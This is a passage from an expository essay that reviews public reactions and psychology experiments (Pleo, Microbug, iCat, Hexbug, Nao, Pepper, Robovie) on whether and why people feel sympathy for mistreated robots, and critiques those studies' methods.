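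hitchBOT also gave people a reason for anger that Spot did not, because its whole trip was a public test of whether strangers would behave decently. Suppose a farmer leaves vegetables by the road with a tin for the money, and one night someone steals the tin. The village may be far angrier than the few coins in it would justify. Nobody thinks that the tin has been hurt, but an arrangement that relied on everyone's honesty has failed, and neighbours may be ashamed that it failed in their village. Zeller told the BBC that hitchBOT had become "an important symbol of trust". If people saw it that way, it makes sense that Philadelphians felt embarrassed and that strangers apologised for humanity. The destruction also seemed to confirm the fear of strangers that Smith and Zeller had hoped to question.

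People can feel these kinds of grief and blame without believing that the robot had any welfare, though some fans may have half believed that hitchBOT suffered. The other explanations are hard to test here because nobody saw the attack. Viewers of Spot watched it stagger, whereas hitchBOT's fans had only the news and a photograph of the wreck. A headless, child-sized body in yellow boots might set off automatic sympathy, and one of the creators told NPR that it was "an upsetting image". The character explanation depends on the attacker's motive, which nobody knows. The electronics were missing, so the attack may have been an ordinary theft by someone who took no pleasure in the damage. People who called the culprits scumbags were guessing at the motive, or perhaps thought that robbing a helpless-looking hitchhiker was bad enough.

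### Robots without a following

Uber Eats delivery robots, plain machines that carry meals along the pavement, arrived in Philadelphia in March 2026 and offer a rough comparison with hitchBOT. *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* (Byrne, 2026) reports that most people barely looked at them, but within weeks somebody had kicked one over and somebody else had sat on one and written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (Arnett, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who advised people to "be the hitchbot attacker you want to see in the world". In October police arrested a 78-year-old woman for blocking a delivery robot. Gizmodo, which had condemned hitchBOT's attackers as scumbags in 2015, joked that some would call her a hero (Dellinger, 2026, *Philadelphia Is Holding the Line on Robot Resistance as Woman Gets Arrested*).

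Both hitchBOT and the delivery robots belonged to someone, so property cannot explain the difference in sympathy. hitchBOT's followers and story might explain it, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to be sure. hitchBOT had a face and asked for help, while a delivery robot takes up room on the pavement on behalf of a large company. Arnett connects the hostility towards delivery robots to distrust of big technology firms and fear for jobs. A supporter of the welfare explanation could add that people are more likely to attribute a mind to something that talks and smiles.

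The artist Madison Polidoro has built a friendlier alternative, a pink robot with blond hair and a lolling tongue, named Orifice the Awebot. But Lindsay Ouellette, who studied robot abuse for her doctorate at Temple University in Philadelphia, told Billy Penn that resembling a person does not protect robots, and that it may matter more whether people accept them. A name and a story may help, since people in laboratory experiments, where nobody's job is at stake, hesitate longer before striking a robot that has both.

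## The Pleo dinosaur: a workshop and the laboratory studies

Most of the people who mourned hitchBOT had never met it. By contrast, at a conference workshop in Geneva in early 2013, about 30 people petted Pleo, a robotic toy baby dinosaur, gave it a name and made clothes for it before the two organisers told them to kill it. Researchers in Germany used the same toy to measure how people's bodies and brains react to violence against a robot.

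### A toy that whimpers

Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, went on sale in 2007. It has green rubbery skin, a large head and big eyes, and its sensors let it respond to sound and touch. When it detects the edge of a table, it pulls in its tail and backs away whimpering. In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (2021), Kate Darling, who studies the law and ethics of robots at the MIT Media Lab, recalls showing hers to a friend. She urged him to lift it by the tail to see what its tilt sensor did. The toy squirmed, shook its head and whimpered, and its cries grew louder the longer he held it. Darling soon asked him to put it down, and they both stroked it. She was embarrassed because she had known exactly how the toy would behave.

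Darling's reaction fits the automatic response explanation very well, since she never believed that the toy was in distress. Children may be less sure that a toy feels nothing. Darling describes an informal test on the radio programme Radiolab, in which six children of about seven or eight held three things upside down. They held a Barbie doll for about five minutes, until their arms tired, and a live hamster for eight seconds on average. They held a Furby, a furry talking toy that says "Me scared!" when turned over, for about a minute. One child thought that Furby could feel pain "sort of", and others said that it was only a toy but felt guilty anyway.

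Some owners enjoyed making Pleo cry. Videos of people "torturing" the toy appeared online soon after its release, according to a paper by Darling quoted in Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* (2013).

### The workshop in Geneva

Darling ran the workshop with Hannes Gassert, one of the organisers of the Lift conference. In her fullest account, they divided the participants into five groups and gave each group a Pleo to play with and name. The groups then dressed their robots in pipe cleaners and coloured paper for a fashion show. After about 45 minutes the organisers announced a coffee break and asked everyone to tie their Pleo to a table leg so that it could not escape.

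When the participants came back, the organisers told them that the robots had tried to escape and needed a beating. People protested. Some tapped their robot softly on the back, one woman swept hers into her arms, and another participant took out the batteries, explaining sheepishly that this would spare it the pain. Darling and Gassert said that they did not mind if the toys got damaged, but this made no difference. They then pulled a cloth off a bench to reveal a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. They had expected at least a few people to say that it was just a robot and start hitting, but everyone refused.

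The organisers improvised, saying that anyone could save their own group's Pleo by taking the hammer to another group's. One woman agreed, and the others stood round her while the organisers egged her on. She stopped in mid-swing, laughing and covering her eyes, and bent down to pet the toy. She tried again and gave up. Finally the organisers threatened to destroy all the robots unless somebody took the hatchet to one. A man volunteered his own group's Pleo and struck it on the neck while some of the others looked away.

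Accounts of the workshop differ. In 2013 Improbable Research quoted Darling as saying that four groups played with the robots for an hour and a half. Hidden Brain's *Could You Kill A Robot*, a 2017 episode on which she appeared, gives five robots and about an hour of play. Zuckerman's *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, his notes on one of her talks, describes six robots and a group of legal scholars.

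Accounts of the ending also differ. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, which relies on a BBC report, a reluctant man delivers "a blow" and the room falls silent. In Darling's book, the dinosaur stops moving only after a few blows, and Gassert notices the pause and proposes a moment of silence for the fallen robot as black humour. The silence in the earlier version sounds like shock or grief, whereas in the later one people were at least partly joking.

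All these accounts come from Darling, directly or at second hand, so their agreement on the main points isn't independent confirmation. Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), a notice from the time, also reports that only one Pleo was "killed".

Darling calls the participants "unsuspecting", which may be an exaggeration. The workshop was titled "Harming and Protecting Robots", and in a description reproduced in IEET's *Harming and Protecting Robots* (2014), the organisers promised that people would explore "the psychology of hurting and killing robots". Anyone who had read this beforehand would have had some idea of what to expect, and might have chosen the workshop because the subject already interested them.

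### Why did they refuse?

The woman who couldn't bring herself to hit another group's Pleo may have felt sorry for it, or she may not have wanted to upset the people beside her who had named and dressed it. The participant who removed the batteries may have half believed that the robot could feel pain, or may have been playing along with the organisers' story about naughty dinosaurs.

The final threat doesn't settle the matter either. Sacrificing one robot to save the rest made sense whether people thought the robots could suffer or had merely grown fond of them. The threat also gave the man with the hatchet a respectable motive, so nobody had to think him cruel.

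The audience makes all of this harder to interpret. When the host of Hidden Brain handed Darling a hammer in front of about 200 people and asked whether she would destroy a Pleo, she refused, partly because doing it "would say something about me as a person". The host had expected her to refuse because smashing it would make her look like a really bad person. Someone can refuse to avoid looking bad without feeling anything for the robot. If they expect other people to judge them, that suggests they think other people hold something like the character explanation.

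The participants also influenced one another. Once a few people had protested and crouched over their robots, it would have been awkward for anyone else to pick up the hammer and say the robot was only a toy. The refusals were therefore not 30 independent decisions. The organisers had spent most of an hour encouraging everybody to treat the robots as characters, and cooperative participants would have kept this up. Darling herself mentions the group's "collective willingness to suspend disbelief".

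To find out what moved people, an experimenter would have to change one thing at a time. Some participants would get a Pleo with its sound switched off, some would get one without a name, some would get a stuffed dinosaur, and some would make their decision alone. When a lawyer in the audience at Darling's talk suggested that stuffed animals might produce the same result, she replied that, according to the researcher Sherry Turkle, children distinguish between robots and stuffed animals. But adults can know the difference and still not want to take a hatchet to a teddy bear they have just named and dressed. Darling says that the workshop "wasn't science", and *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (Lalji, 2015) reports that it inspired her to run more controlled experiments, in which people struck small robot bugs.

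In the discussion afterwards, the participants said mistreating the Pleos had made them uncomfortable. But most thought it would be ridiculous to protect robots by law, a possibility Darling's *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) had explored. They all agreed the robot was an unfeeling machine. Darling thought their faces in the photographs contradicted this. However, the photographs can only show that people were upset, and Darling's own Pleo had upset her even though she knew it felt nothing.

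### Sweat and self-reports

Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten, a researcher at the University of Duisburg-Essen, became interested in the question because of a YouTube video of people destroying a robot dinosaur. According to Mental Floss' *New Study Shows Humans Feel Empathy for Robots*, the video amused her, but she also felt bad for the dinosaur. She and her colleagues then tested 40 people individually instead of relying on a group's reactions.

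In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed every participant two kinds of video. In one, somebody treated a Pleo kindly, and it purred and babbled. In the other, somebody kicked, punched, strangled and dropped it, and it cried and choked. Some participants had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, and the rest had never seen one.

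The researchers asked people how they felt and also measured their skin conductance. Arousal makes the sweat glands more active, so the skin conducts electricity better. People have little control over this response, which makes it a useful measure here because many find it strange to talk about their feelings towards a machine.

Participants were more aroused during the torture video than during the friendly one. Afterwards they reported more negative feelings, fewer positive ones, and concern for the robot. Nobody had asked them to hit anything, so they had no need to worry about looking cruel. This makes it unlikely that the distress in Geneva came entirely from the audience and the shared mood.

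But arousal does not necessarily mean pity, since people also sweat more when they laugh or when a sudden noise startles them. The two videos differed in their sounds and movements as well as in whether anyone mistreated the robot, and crying and choking are unpleasant to hear whatever makes them. Someone who felt both amused and sorry, as Rosenthal-von der Pütten had, would probably produce a strong reading for both reasons. Viewers did report pity, but people watching a whimpering toy can easily guess which answer a researcher expects.

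Playing with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand made no detectable difference. This is surprising if the refusals in Geneva depended on an hour of bonding, but ten minutes is short, and an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a modest effect.

Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*, tested the effect of a longer acquaintance by giving students a palm-sized robot called Cozmo to take home for five days. Before and after, the students had their brains scanned while they watched videos in which Cozmo or a woman appeared to receive painful or pleasant electric stimulation. The 26 students in the final sample played with the robot for just over three hours on average. Afterwards, they did not rate its pain as more intense, and the brain areas associated with empathy for pain did not respond to it more strongly. Perhaps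 attachment takes longer than this, as it did for hitchBOT's followers. Or perhaps people's feelings while watching such a video depend mostly on the robot's cries and movements, as the automatic response explanation implies.

### Fourteen people in a scanner

The German team's second study compared the robot with a human victim. In *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues (2014) scanned 14 people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while they watched videos. fMRI tracks blood flow, which increases in parts of the brain that are working harder. According to Bushwick's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the videos showed a person dressed in green, the small green robot and a green box. In some videos, someone treated these affectionately, for example by petting the robot or massaging the person.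 In others, someone was violent, shaking or dropping the victim or putting a plastic bag over its head.

Affection towards the person and towards the robot produced similar activity in the limbic structures, a set of brain areas involved in emotion. But Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots* reports much greater limbic activity when participants saw someone mistreat the person than the robot. Cross and colleagues locate the difference in the right putamen, an area deep in the brain involved in processing emotion. Participants also reported some empathy for the robot and more for the person.

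Mental Floss told its readers that people empathise with robots as much as with other people. It quoted Rosenthal-von der Pütten, who had expected a much weaker response to the robot and was struck that her team "did not find large differences in brain activation". But the press release for the study, *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013), had said that participants seemed to feel more concern for the human victim. The study also had only 14 participants, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Cross and colleagues warn that most brain imaging studies have too few participants to detect real effects reliably.

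The box provided a comparison with a plain object, which Bartneck and Keijsers's experiment lacked, but a box doesn't cry or struggle. Smithsonian Magazine points out that dolls or stuffed animals might arouse the same empathy as the robot, in which case the reaction would have little to do with robots in particular.

### Brain activity and belief

Researchers can't tell from activity in a brain area alone what a person is thinking or feeling, because most areas take part in many kinds of mental activity. Cross and colleagues raise this problem about the "pain matrix", the areas that respond both when people are in pain and when they watch others in pain. Some researchers think that parts of this network respond to anything striking, painful or not, so watching a man put a plastic bag over a toy dinosaur could activate them just because it is striking.

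Even if the activity reflected empathy, it would not show that the participants believed the robot could suffer. Readers who grieve for a character in a novel presumably show some of the same brain activity as people who grieve for a real person. We should therefore expect a similar response to a person and a robot whether lifelike cues set off sympathy automatically or people half believe that the robot has feelings, so we can't use the similarity to decide which explanation is right.

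The stronger response to the human victim is just as ambiguous. Defenders of the welfare explanation can say that people felt more for the person because they think people suffer and robots don't. But a human body also gives richer cues than a toy, and Cross and colleagues note that we spend our whole lives learning to read other people and hardly any time with robots.

Distress at the sight of suffering can also be concern for the victim or simply a wish to end one's own discomfort, which psychologists call personal distress. Measuring sweat alone can't distinguish the two. *Virtual milgram*, a study in which participants inflicted pain on a computer-generated woman, tried to do so by combining brain scans with personality questionnaires. In Geneva, the people who crouched protectively over their robots seem to have felt concern, while those who covered their eyes may just have wanted not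 to see.

### Changing the victim

Pleo's cries might account for much of the reaction to it. A later, much larger experiment used silent victims. *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions* (Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues, 2022) showed each of 417 people, mostly young adults with an average age of 21, one of four 11-second videos online. In each video, a man called Carlos thrusts the victim against a table, suffocates them with a plastic bag and then tightens a rope round their neck. The victim is a man, a woman, or a small humanoid robot called NAO, presented as either male or female. The researchers named the victim Alejandro or Alejandra and filmed them from behind so that differences in facial expression could not affect the results.

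The researchers combined the answers into scores on which a positive number means agreement. Viewers felt more sympathy for the human victims (0.56) than for the robots (0.32) and were somewhat more distressed by the humans' treatment (0.24 against 0.14), but sympathy for the robots was clearly above zero. This supports the German finding that people feel for a mistreated robot but feel more for a mistreated person, and it shows that a robot does not have to whimper to get sympathy.

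Viewers of the robot tended to agree that it seemed to be in pain, frightened and suffering (0.23), yet they denied that it could have such experiences (−0.49). These answers are consistent if people distinguish how a thing looks from what they believe about it, as when someone says that a stick in water looks bent but knows it is straight. The second score needs some caution because viewers on average also denied this capacity to the human victims (−0.20). Nobody can seriously believe that a man being strangled feels nothing, so some participants probably misread the questions or answered carelessly.

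The victim's apparent gender mattered more for distress than whether it was human. Viewers who saw a female victim scored 0.30 on distress, compared with 0.08 for a male victim, and this effect did not clearly differ between human and robot victims. Viewers credited male and female victims with practically the same capacity for experience. If concern follows that capacity, as the welfare explanation holds, it is hard to explain why a robot called Alejandra upset people more than one called Alejandro.

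Two of the other explanations are consistent with this result. A female name and appearance may automatically trigger a protective response. Or the scene may have reminded viewers of men who strangle their wives and girlfriends, making Carlos seem a worse man for acting it out on a female figure. People who had been victims of psychological aggression in the past year also reported slightly more distress, which suggests that some viewers were thinking about violence between people. Garcia Goo and colleagues add that people may play down the harm when the victim is male.

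Men were more amused by the abuse of the robot than by the abuse of a person, though on average they still disagreed that it was funny. The researchers also measured hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism towards women, and support for social hierarchy. People who scored higher on these felt less sympathy for the victim and found the abuse funnier, but they credited the victim with more capacity for feeling. These correlations were weak, and the sample included viewers who saw a human victim. Still, they fit poorly with the view that people feel sorry for a victim to the extent that they believe it can suffer.

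## Asked to smash a robot bug or switch off a robot that objects

In the 2000s, Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues at the Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands ran several experiments in which participants had to hurt a robot themselves, rather than just watch a video of robot abuse and answer questions about it. Participants did this one at a time, not in a group like the one in Geneva.

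In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) first repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot. In Milgram's version, an experimenter told volunteers to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. The robot that replaced the actor had a face that could show emotion, its arms shook harder as the voltage rose, and it said things like "Please, please stop." All 20 participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's version. The participants showed compassion for the robot but continued whenever the experimenter urged them to.

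Everyone reached the top of the scale, so the result can't show whether some people minded more than others. The researchers therefore looked for a harsher act and for measurements that could differ from person to person.

### A hammer and a dial

In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) gave each of 25 design students a torch and three minutes to play with a Crawling Microbug, a cheap robot that walks towards light. Fourteen students got a "smart" robot that followed the torch well. The other 11 got a "stupid" one that wandered about because the researchers had turned down one of its two light sensors. A computer then told every student that their robot had not evolved enough intelligence, however it had behaved. The experimenter gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot at once, before it could pass on its genes to the next generation of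 robots.

The students hit the stupid robot 9.64 times on average and the smart one 3.36 times. They had to keep hitting until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, so the number of blows also depended on how hard and how accurately they struck. The difference doesn't necessarily mean they had more mercy on the smart robot. Someone who tapped the robot ten times might have hated the task or enjoyed it. A robot that wanders at random may also be harder to hit squarely.

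Bartneck and colleagues saw this problem. A student who thought the robot was alive might have killed it with one heavy blow to spare it any suffering, or might have hit it gently several times to do as little damage as possible. The videos showed both patterns. The number of blows was not clearly related to the number of pieces the robot broke into. The women tended to hit more often than the men, although they thought the robot more intelligent, and the researchers suspected this was because the women were less used to hammers. The researchers had also meant to time how long each student hesitated, but a camera fault lost the sound. Almost all the students giggled or laughed as they killed the robot, and several objected, including one who said, "This is inhumane!"

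The follow-up experiment did measure hesitation. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play Mastermind, a game of guessing hidden colours, alongside a talking robot called iCat. The robot gave some participants good advice and others poor advice. It was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting it was its turn.

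The participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. After eight minutes the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to do it, and the iCat began to plead, saying things like "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Its speech slowed as the participant turned a dial, and stopped when the dial reached "off". The researchers took the idea from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an astronaut disconnects the computer HAL.

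All 38 participants included in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if it had been clever and agreeable, 17.7 if it had been agreeable but unhelpful, 15.3 if it had been clever but disagreeable, and 11.8 if it had been neither clever nor agreeable. Each group had only 8 or 11 people, and times varied widely within groups, so a few slow participants may account for much of the difference.

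Bartneck and colleagues argued that people hesitated because the robot had helped them and they wanted to return the favour. They reasoned that sparing the robot is only a favour if switching it off is bad for it, so people must have seen it as alive to some degree. This is the welfare explanation, or close to it. But the students who rated a desktop computer kindly when answering on that same computer also seemed to be returning a courtesy, and nobody supposes they thought it was alive. People may follow a social rule without believing what would justify it. The measured hesitation also included the time the iCat spent pleading, so anyone who politely let it finish would have counted as hesitating.

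Neither the measurements reported for the iCat nor the questionnaire in the hammer experiment covered whether the robot seemed alive. In 2008 Bartneck and Hu acknowledged that it was speculation to say the hammer-wielding students had seen the Microbug as "sort of alive". They wrote that many of their arguments were not scientifically proven and that they meant to stimulate discussion. They also considered that the smart robot may simply have seemed more expensive, since people are more careful with expensive things.

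### Frank the Hexbug

Kate Darling designed her experiment partly to deal with this problem of cost. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, reasoned that if people pause because they feel for the robot, more compassionate people should pause for longer, whereas compassion should make no difference if they pause only because the robot looks valuable.

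They recruited 101 people, aged 18 to 57, through university mailing lists. Each person watched a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy, which either scuttled around an enclosure or sat still. The experimenter then put the toy on a board with a hidden magnet to hold it in place, handed the person a mallet and said, "strike the object with the mallet." Participants had not known they would be asked to do this.

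Some participants first read a short story about the toy. In one story, it was named Frank, was friendly and easily distracted, liked red, and had been excited ever since he played with some other bugs. In the other, it was an "object" with no name or feelings that had been around the lab for months and had been behaving oddly since it got out of the building. A third group read nothing. The three story conditions and two kinds of movement made six groups of 16 to 18 people.

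The researchers timed how long people took to strike after the instruction ended. If someone had misheard, the clock restarted after the experimenter's answer, but a question like "Will it hurt him?" counted as hesitation. The researchers assigned anyone who refused to strike a time one second longer than the longest measured.

People hesitated for an average of 3.53 seconds with no story, 5.44 seconds with the story about Frank and 6.06 seconds with the one about the nameless object. These differences barely reached statistical significance on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither would have been significant on the more usual two-tailed test. The evidence is stronger for toys that sat still. With those toys, people who had read a story waited 6.45 seconds and the others 2.58, a difference that remained significant after correcting for multiple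 comparisons. But the researchers decided to look at these groups separately only after seeing the data.

Movement made no overall difference (4.84 seconds with it and 5.13 without). This fits poorly with the automatic response explanation, under which lifelike movement should be among the strongest triggers of sympathy. However, some participants mentioned disliking cockroaches, and a scuttling toy may have disgusted them enough to cancel out any sympathy. The researchers also suggest that the stories led people to expect more than such a simple toy could do. Darling told Lalji that she thought movement was "the big driver" of people's emotional responses to robots, although her own experiment had not found this.

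Frank has moods and a favourite colour, while the other story gives the toy no inner life, except perhaps in the remark about its odd behaviour. If people hesitated out of concern for the robot's welfare, they should have hesitated longer over Frank, but they hesitated at least as long over the nameless toy. They may have found it harder to smash something with a history, as many people would with an old family teapot.

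### Empathic concern

After striking the robot bug, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire on empathy as a stable trait. It measured empathic concern (the tendency to feel compassion for others), proneness to personal distress, and how readily a person identifies with characters in films and novels. The researchers split participants into high-scoring and low-scoring halves on each measure.

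People with high empathic concern hesitated for 6.39 seconds and those with low empathic concern for 3.55. The other two measures made no clear difference. In the groups whose toy sat still, empathic concern was moderately correlated with hesitation among people who had read a story (0.37, where 1 is a perfect match) but slightly negatively correlated among those who had read nothing (−0.12), so compassionate people were not slower to hit things in general. Darling said in Lalji's interview that these people "didn't much care about the object when it was just an object", but that the name and story affected them a great deal.

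Darling and colleagues conclude that stories make people empathise with robots and therefore hesitate. Compassionate people paused longer, but only when they had been given a story about the robot. This is the best evidence so far that a pause can express sympathy, because neither puzzlement nor the price of the toy easily explains that pattern. One participant wrote of feeling "sympathy with him" because, like the robot, they had been at the lab for a few months.

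But empathic concern is a tendency to feel for other people, and a compassionate participant may have been thinking of the people in the lab, since one of them was probably fond of a toy that had a name and had lived there for months. The participants also rated their own compassion after striking the toy, and those who had just hesitated over Frank may have felt more compassionate than usual. The researchers assumed this would not affect the scores because the questionnaire measures a lasting trait.

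Darling told Lalji that her team could essentially establish from people's behaviour with the robots whether they had high or low empathic tendencies, but the data don't support this for individuals. A correlation of 0.37 means that differences in empathic concern account for only about 14% of the variation in how people ranked on hesitation. Many compassionate people must therefore have struck quickly, and many of the less compassionate slowly.

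### "Please do not switch me off!"

Smashing a robot destroys somebody's property, but switching one off does no damage, so property damage hardly matters when people decide whether to switch off a robot that objects. The situation is also unfamiliar, because nobody switches off a human being at the end of a conversation. According to *It was Tragic*, designers rarely think about the moment when a robot is switched off.

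Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested 85 people at the University of Duisburg-Essen, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes alone with the small humanoid robot Nao, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled what the robot said. It was chatty with some people, joking that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and businesslike with others, only recording their answers.

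A voice over the loudspeakers then said, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For 43 of the participants, Nao cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared it would not "brighten up again". For the other 42 it stayed silent.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot object left it on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. That is a large effect for one line of speech, although most who heard the objection still switched the robot off. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike made no clear difference to the decision.

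The researchers asked all 14 people who had left the robot on why they did so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it had said it was afraid, and six did not want to act against its will. Three wrote that they had been given a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. A 21-year-old man wrote that fear is a strong emotion and that "as a good human" you don't want to make anything or anyone feel it.

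The most common reasons are about the robot itself, as the welfare explanation predicts. The remark about being a good human is closer to the character explanation, applied to the speaker's own conduct. But people who write "he was scared" may be describing how the robot behaved, just as they would say that a character in a film was scared. Participants also had little reason to press the button, so some may have gone along with Nao's request out of ordinary politeness.

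The iCat also begged, yet everyone switched it off, even though they thought this would destroy its personality for good. The difference may be due to the wording, since Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's were only offered the option. Even so, Horstmann's participants rated how the offer had sounded at an average of 2.92 on a scale from 1 (request) to 5 (free choice), so many of those who switched Nao off may have thought the experimenter wanted them to.

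The hesitation times were harder to interpret. People took an average of 10.0 seconds to switch off a robot that objected, counting from the end of its plea, and 4.7 seconds to switch off a silent one. When the robot objected, they took 14.4 seconds if it had been businesslike and 6.2 seconds if it had been chatty. They liked the chatty robot better, which suggests that hesitation did not reflect affection. Horstmann and colleagues think the businesslike robot's outburst confused people because it had shown no emotion until then. People who were keen on technology also waited longer when the robot objected, perhaps because they were curious about what it would do next.

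These averages leave out people who never pressed the button, who were presumably the most reluctant. The Hexbug experiment counted people who never struck the robot as the slowest of all, so "hesitation" means something rather different in the two studies.

### Asking people why they paused

Katie Riddoch and Emily Cross, who had worked together on the study in which students took a Cozmo robot home, tried a more direct method in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (2021). They told people to hit a robot and then asked them what they had been thinking.

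The researchers used Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. Participants in Glasgow drew it, watched it pretend to play the saxophone and talked to it about a shopping list. Later the experimenter gave them safety goggles and a metal mallet, told them this Pepper was specially made to break in a way that was easy to repair, and asked for "one hard hit on the head". The experimenter stopped participants as soon as they stood up to do it. The researchers analysed interviews with 65 people, aged 18 to 83. Three had refused to hit the robot, and 44 had stood up to do it without protesting.

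Sympathy was one reason people paused. Sixteen felt some connection to Pepper after about ten minutes together, and nine compared hitting it to hitting a child, a puppy or another creature that couldn't fight back. Twenty-four described a conflict between what they knew and what they felt. One said that "the logical part of my brain" saw no problem with hitting Pepper with a hammer, but that it still seemed someone would be upset. The automatic response explanation predicts this kind of conflict.

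Riddoch and Cross also count 33 people who saw Pepper as a social presence, or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. We can't tell from that figure how many thought the robot could suffer, because it includes people who may only have called it "she".

Concern for property was at least as common. Twenty-five people worried about the cost, and 30 disliked destroying property in general. One person compared hitting Pepper to smashing a toaster that engineers had worked hard to perfect. These worries probably mattered more with Pepper than with a Hexbug, which is cheap enough that Darling's participants each received one as a reward.

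Many people were puzzled. Thirty said they had needed time to take in the request after a long stretch of questionnaires and computer tasks, and 18 had been thinking about the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic. Seven others wondered how to do the most damage, and one of them wanted to be the first to break the robot properly. The length of a pause would not distinguish these people from someone close to tears.

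Another 13 were afraid of how Pepper might react. Some expected it to scream, and one thought it might hit back. Those who feared a scream may have dreaded the robot's distress, their own discomfort or an embarrassing scene.

Obedience has the opposite effect, because it hides reluctance. Thirty-seven people said they had not wanted to hit Pepper but had stood up because they thought the experiment required it. One said they would have refused if the experimenter had asked them to hit a personal robot at home. Counting refusals alone would have suggested that only three people minded. Similarly, all 20 of Bartneck's participants went to 450 volts, but they may have minded much more than their behaviour showed.

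Fear of looking bad is the hardest motive to detect, because people may not admit to it. Four participants suspected a test of their morality and three thought of Milgram's experiment, which would give anyone a reason to look reluctant. But the same fear can also make people comply faster. One participant agreed to hit Pepper to avoid being rude, and somebody else might do it quickly to avoid seeming sentimental about a machine.

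The interviews also have weaknesses. People were explaining themselves to the experimenter who had just told them to hit the robot, and they may have invented reasons afterwards. One researcher sorted nearly all the answers into categories. A second coder sorted only six of the interviews, and illness prevented the two from discussing the changes this called for. The counts are best read as evidence that all these motives occur and as a rough guide to how common each one is.

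### Separating the motives

Hesitation time doesn't separate these motives, so a better experiment would measure what people will give up to avoid hurting the robot. Marieke Wieringa, who ran the experiments about the stabbed robot George, did something like this for her doctorate. According to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, participants could do a boring task or shake a robot, and the longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds.

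The choice removes much of the pressure to obey, since the experimenter has no obvious preference. It also shifts attention from how long people take to what they decide, so puzzlement matters less, especially after a practice round with a cardboard box. A few additions would deal with the remaining motives:

- To remove worries about property, the experimenter could explain that the lab will dismantle the robot for parts that afternoon, whatever the participant chooses.
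- To remove the fear of looking bad, a computer could overrule the participant's choice at random in a third of cases. Nobody who saw the robot being shaken would then know whether the participant had chosen it.
- To separate pity from dislike of the noise, some participants could get a robot that gives off an equally loud and unpleasant alarm. If they work just as hard to avoid the alarm, the whimpering may only have hurt their ears.

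A further change would show whether people care about the robot or about their own part in hurting it. The experimenter could tell half of the participants that if they choose the boring task, a machine will shake the robot for just as long. A person worried about the robot would then have no reason to do the boring task. Someone who objects to shaking the robot themselves would still choose the task, either because they think shaking it would be cruel or because they can't bring themselves to do it. To distinguish these two reasons, the experimenter could ask some people to decide a day in advance, since an automatic reluctance should be weaker when the robot isn't whimpering in front of them.

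Such an experiment would need far more people than the studies above. It would take about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Bartneck's iCat groups had 8 or 11 people, and Darling's had 16 to 18 before she combined them.

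## Do witnesses think the robot itself was wronged?

Psychologists at the University of Washington gathered the best evidence for the welfare explanation by interviewing children and teenagers who had just seen someone mistreat a robot. A witness's opinion of the act is easier to interpret than that of someone asked to hit a robot, who also has to think about the experimenter, the robot's price and how the blow will look.

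### Robovie in the closet

In a study published in 2012 by Peter Kahn and his colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015), a doctoral thesis that Kahn supervised, describes how the session ended. An experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn in a game of I Spy and ordered it into a closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair and hurt its feelings, and that it was afraid of the dark, but the experimenter made it go in anyway.

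In the interviews, 54% of the children said it had not been all right to put the robot in the closet, 98% said the same about a person, and none objected to a broom.

A child who says "not all right" may be thinking of the robot, or that the machine was expensive or somebody would be angry. The researchers therefore counted an answer as a moral judgment on Robovie's behalf only if the child said that the act was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a distant country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was Robovie's own welfare or fair treatment. The question about the distant country screens out objections based on local manners. By this standard, 31% of the children thought that the experimenter had wronged Robovie. The standard is demanding, since only 74% met it when the victim was a person.

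Most of the children thought that Robovie had feelings (60%) and could be sad (64%). Only 14% called it a living being, and 38% placed it somewhere between living and not living. Since 31% met the standard for thinking that the experimenter had wronged Robovie, at least 29% believed it had feelings but did not meet that standard. Believing that a robot has feelings doesn't seem to be enough for children to think it was wronged, although the test will miss some real concern, because a quarter of children fail it even when it is about a human being.

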